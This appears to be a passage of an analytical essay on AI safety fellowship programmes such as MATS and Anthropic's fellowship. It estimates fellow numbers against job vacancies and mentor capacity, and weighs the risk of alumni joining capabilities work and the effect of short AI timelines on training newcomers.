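Żurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows finishing in 2026 covers technical research, and she guesses that governance and policy programmes will add a few hundred more. These fellows receive very different amounts of training. MATS takes about 120 full-time fellows per round, while SPAR, a remote mentoring programme run by the non-profit Kairos, has more than 300 participants.

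In September 2025 about 600 people were doing technical work full-time at organisations known for AI safety, and about 500 were doing policy and other non-technical work. Both figures are probably too low, because they leave out many university researchers and people whose employers don't describe their work as AI safety. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

Nobody seems to have published the total number of vacancies, but the formula for growing fields, posts × (growth + departures), gives a rough estimate. The table assumes that 10% of staff leave each year and that 2,250 technical fellows finish.

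| Technical posts at the start | Growth over the year | Vacancies | Vacancies per 100 fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 186 | 8 |
| 600 | 100% | 660 | 29 |
| 1,200 (if the count missed half) | 21% | 372 | 17 |
| 1,200 (if the count missed half) | 100% | 1,320 | 59 |

Some employers are growing this fast. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and the non-profit FAR AI was doubling. But he was naming fast-growing teams, and the whole field is unlikely to match them.

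Some fellows don't want a safety job straight away because they are returning to a degree, taking another fellowship or already have an employer. If a third of fellows are not looking, the range rises to between 12 and 88 vacancies per 100 job seekers. Fellows also compete with experienced people from other fields and earlier fellows who are still looking. So there were probably fewer technical safety jobs in 2026 than fellows who wanted one, though the size of the gap is very uncertain.

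This is hard to reconcile with Clay's 80% unless the people in his sample did much better than most. They may have, since his nine programmes are among the more selective and many of their alumni entered the field when fewer people were competing for jobs. Clay also had no formal definition of working in AI safety, so some of the people he counted may not have had permanent posts.

There is no published total for mentors either. MATS has more than 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in a round. If every programme had that ratio, and each mentor took part in three rounds a year, 2,250 fellows would need about 625 mentors, which is roughly the size of the entire technical workforce in the September 2025 count. Most programmes must therefore have fewer mentors per fellow than MATS.

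The hours are more manageable. Supervising 2,250 fellows for an hour a week over 12 weeks takes 27,000 hours, or about 14 people working full-time for a year. Junior staff need far more supervision than that. If organisations hired 500 of the fellows and gave each five hours of a senior researcher's time a week, 45 weeks a year, that would take 112,500 hours, or the full-time work of 56 people. If a quarter of 600 technical staff were senior enough to supervise, they would spend more than a third of their time on it. The field can therefore train many more people than it can supervise as employees.

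### Hundreds of applicants and unfilled posts

Employers complain that they can't find people to hire, even though applicants report trouble finding jobs. Kidd said in the same interview that hiring managers have money and know what they need, but that applicants fall short of their standards. Managers already have little time to spare. He thought one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. A new employee who needs a lot of help may therefore take more work from the team than they contribute.

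*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) suggests that employers are also too cautious. It draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. Another said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked ready for the next stage. Yet posts stay open for months, and some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

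The employers had some reason for caution. Candidates with impressive CVs sometimes did badly when given real work, and one recruiter met applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs. The study also probably missed people who found jobs easily, because the professionals in it were still trying to enter the field, and many had come forward after reading an earlier article on the subject.

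The number of applications is a poor measure of how many people want jobs. If 500 people each apply for 40 of 100 posts, each post receives an average of 200 applications, even though there are only five people per post.

### Who employers are looking for

MATS sorts technical researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments and develop an existing line of research. Connectors come up with new lines of research, and amplifiers manage projects and help other researchers do more. Kidd said that most openings are for iterators. Hardly anyone hires connectors, because the good ones tend to run their own organisations already. Amplifiers are most in demand at organisations with 10 to 30 staff, which need managers who also understand research.

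Employers seem to agree that demand will shift away from iterators as AI does more of the routine work, but it is less clear which type they will want instead. Kidd expected amplifiers to be the most sought-after type within a year or two, while most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up.

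The shortage that matters most for fellowships is of people who can lead research, because each leader creates work for others. One reply to Holton's evaluation of AI Safety Camp argued that competent software engineers are already arriving in large numbers, so the field can grow only as fast as it finds people who can scope and lead useful projects. A fellowship that turns ten capable programmers into research assistants does little to relieve this shortage, whereas helping one experienced researcher start a team may create jobs for several of those ten.

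The most acute shortage may be outside research. In April 2026 Kairos argued in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that the field lacks generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. Its evidence is mostly its own experience of running talent programmes, and the same post advertised a new one. But training does favour researchers. The new programme's first cohort, described in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, had 27 people in a year when research programmes expected more than 2,000.

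Other shortages are narrower. Żurek reports that nearly half of the AI company jobs on one widely used careers site asked for information security skills, which few fellowships teach. She also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive grants. Governance organisations want people who understand both the technology and how governments work, but little public information exists about how many they would hire.

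### Fellowships run by AI companies

A company that runs a fellowship can hire the fellows itself. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's four-month programme since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. That would be at least 70 people if all 200 have finished, but could be fewer if some are still fellows. Anthropic says many others work on safety elsewhere but doesn't give a number.

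This figure is unusually clear because it covers one employer and one kind of job, but it doesn't measure how many people the programme added to the field. Anthropic selects the fellows, watches them work for four months and then chooses whom to keep, so the programme is partly a long job interview. Anthropic might have hired some of the same people directly. The rate would also fall if Anthropic's safety teams stopped growing.

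The rate may already have fallen. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of an earlier description, gives a rate of more than 40% for the first cohort. It also says that over 80% of that cohort produced papers, while Anthropic now says that over 65% of all fellows have published. The difference in publication rates is less of a concern because recent fellows have had less time to finish a paper.

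OpenAI's pilot fellowship started on 14 September and runs until 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows have OpenAI mentors and can work from a shared office in Berkeley, but they cannot access the company's internal systems. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. Its announcement gives neither the number of fellows nor a hiring target. OpenAI's hiring rate will be hard to compare with Anthropic's because OpenAI presents its programme as support for outside researchers.

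### Alumni who help build more powerful AI

Clay estimated that 4.5% of his sample, about 30 people, worked outside the safety teams at companies building the most advanced AI. Some may work on policy or security, but others presumably work on AI capabilities. Critics argue that fellowships speed up AI development by giving talented people skills and contacts that AI companies want.

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, replied that most MATS fellows would have gone into AI anyway. The typical fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. MATS also advertised mainly to people interested in AI safety and paid much less than technology company internships. He estimated that one additional typical MATS fellow working on safety is worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, because safety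 has more easy problems left and much capabilities work is unimportant.

A simple model gives a similar answer. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and what matters is how much safety work people finish before AI becomes dangerous. One more safety researcher increases that work by 0.1%. One more capabilities researcher increases their number by 0.01%. If AI progress speeds up by the same proportion, the time left for safety work shrinks by about 0.01%. So:

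one safety researcher offsets 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 capabilities researchers

If AI progress depends mostly on computing power, extra capabilities researchers matter less. If 10% more of them sped up progress by only 3%, for example, one safety researcher would offset about 33 capabilities researchers.

MATS alumni working on safety outnumber those working on capabilities by about eight to one, so on these assumptions the programme does far more good than harm. However, the result depends on how many people work in each field. If only 2,000 people do capabilities research that matters, one safety researcher offsets just two of them, though eight to one would still be a comfortable margin.

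A better ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is not enough to show that training helps, though some supporters make this cruder version of the argument. If training added 500 people to each side, capabilities researchers would outnumber safety researchers by 7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. But if safety researchers ran out of useful things to do, the extra 500 would add little, while the extra capabilities researchers would still bring dangerous AI closer. Governments would also have less time to respond, which the model leaves out.

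Safety research can make AI more powerful. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", and gave the example of training models on human feedback. Researchers developed this technique partly to make AI do what people intend, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. In the model, a safety researcher would have to speed up AI progress as much as ten capabilities researchers do to cancel out their contribution to safety. Few safety researchers have that much effect, but those who developed training on human feedback may have.

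Averages also miss rare cases that could matter more than hundreds of ordinary careers, such as the founding of a major AI company. Some critics trace the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic partly to earlier efforts to get people to take AI risk seriously. Defenders reply that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies must also credit them with the wider movement to reduce the risks, and counting alumni offers no good way to settle the disagreement.

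Using the model also requires knowing how many people a programme added to each side, which the eight-to-one figure doesn't show. Suppose 10 of every 100 fellows go into capabilities. If 15 would have done so without the fellowship, the programme has taken five people away from capabilities work. If only two would have, it has added eight. Kidd's claim that most fellows were heading for AI anyway makes the first case plausible, but a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed selection would be better evidence.

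### If AI soon does much of the research

A fellowship that produces lasting researchers is worth less if AI takes over most of the research within a few years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, moved the group's forecasts much earlier. All its authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Earlier in the year, Kidd was planning around forecasts of human-level AI in about 2033, with a 20% chance by 2028.

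AI can already do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. These problems suited AI because the agents could measure whether a method had worked. Junior researchers often start with similar problems because they too can measure their results.

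AI is worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

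These results fit what employers told MATS in late 2025. They expected that within two to five years, demand would fall for junior people who carry out experiments and rise for people with good research judgement. They also said experienced engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept.

If people will still be needed for their judgement, fellowships should try to teach it, but nobody knows how well they do that in three months, and the 77% doesn't show how newcomers would score. A fellowship could give a test like *TASTE* to its fellows before and after the programme, and to applicants who narrowly missed a place on the same dates. That would take an afternoon and provide an answer years before any career data were available.

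### Newcomers or experienced people

The next MATS cohort starts on 19 January 2027 and finishes in mid-April. The table shows how much working time different people would have if AI took over most of the research at the end of 2027 or the end of 2032. It assumes that the new fellow takes six months to find a job.

| | Starts work | Before the end of 2027 | Before the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
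| New fellow | Mid-October 2027 | 2.5 months | 5 years 2.5 months |
| Experienced person, hired within a month | February 2027 | 11 months | 5 years 11 months |
| Experienced person, hired after eight months | September 2027 | 4 months | 5 years 4 months |

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, experienced people hired quickly would have more than four times as long to contribute as a fellow would. If the forecast is five years too early, they would have only 14% longer, and the fellow might have caught up with them in skill. In either case, an eight-month hiring process removes most of the extra time. Employers who believe the short forecasts therefore have a strong reason to hire faster.

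Another argument for training fewer, more experienced people is that they need less supervision, and some can soon supervise others. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) thought that perhaps half of the people starting in the field over the next year would never catch up with AI at research. The commenter would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. Żurek also thinks new technical programmes would do the most good if they aimed at more senior people or at skills the field still lacks.

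Asya Bergal, who funds such programmes at Coefficient Giving, disagrees about beginners. She replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of becoming involved, so most training is still worthwhile even if AI advances very quickly. She makes a partial exception for school pupils. She sees many successful cases through her job, but she is less likely to hear from people who spent a year trying and gave up.

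Another commenter argued that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation, not from technical research. If so, newcomers could be useful as writers or policy staff even if AI outperforms them at research. The first commenter accepted this for policy and communications, but pointed out that newcomers who can't contribute to research will find it harder to attract mentors, because mentors gain little from working with them.

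AI could also make newcomers more valuable. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd considers a prediction that AI systems available soon could speed up AI research 30-fold. If each safety researcher could direct that much extra work, adding one person then would be like adding 30 now. But the newcomer would need to be able to tell good results from bad, a skill employers would also want in a senior hire. And if the AI needed little direction, an extra person would add almost nothing.

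Short forecasts also change what a fellowship should count as success. A paper that fellows finish in March 2027 is useful whether or not they are still researchers in 2030. *TASTE* itself came out of Anthropic's fellowship. A programme that expects AI to take over soon should therefore care more about the research fellows do during the programme, and choose mentors and projects accordingly. It would also have less reason to accept beginners whose first project is mainly practice.

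If the forecasts of short timelines are wrong, it would be a mistake to stop training newcomers, because the field would run out of people to promote in a few years. Universities can't quickly replace fellowships, since a PhD takes longer. This justifies keeping some places for beginners, but not 2,000 a year. As long as good fellows are struggling to find jobs, an extra place for someone who can lead a team will probably add more than one for a beginner who needs a team to join.
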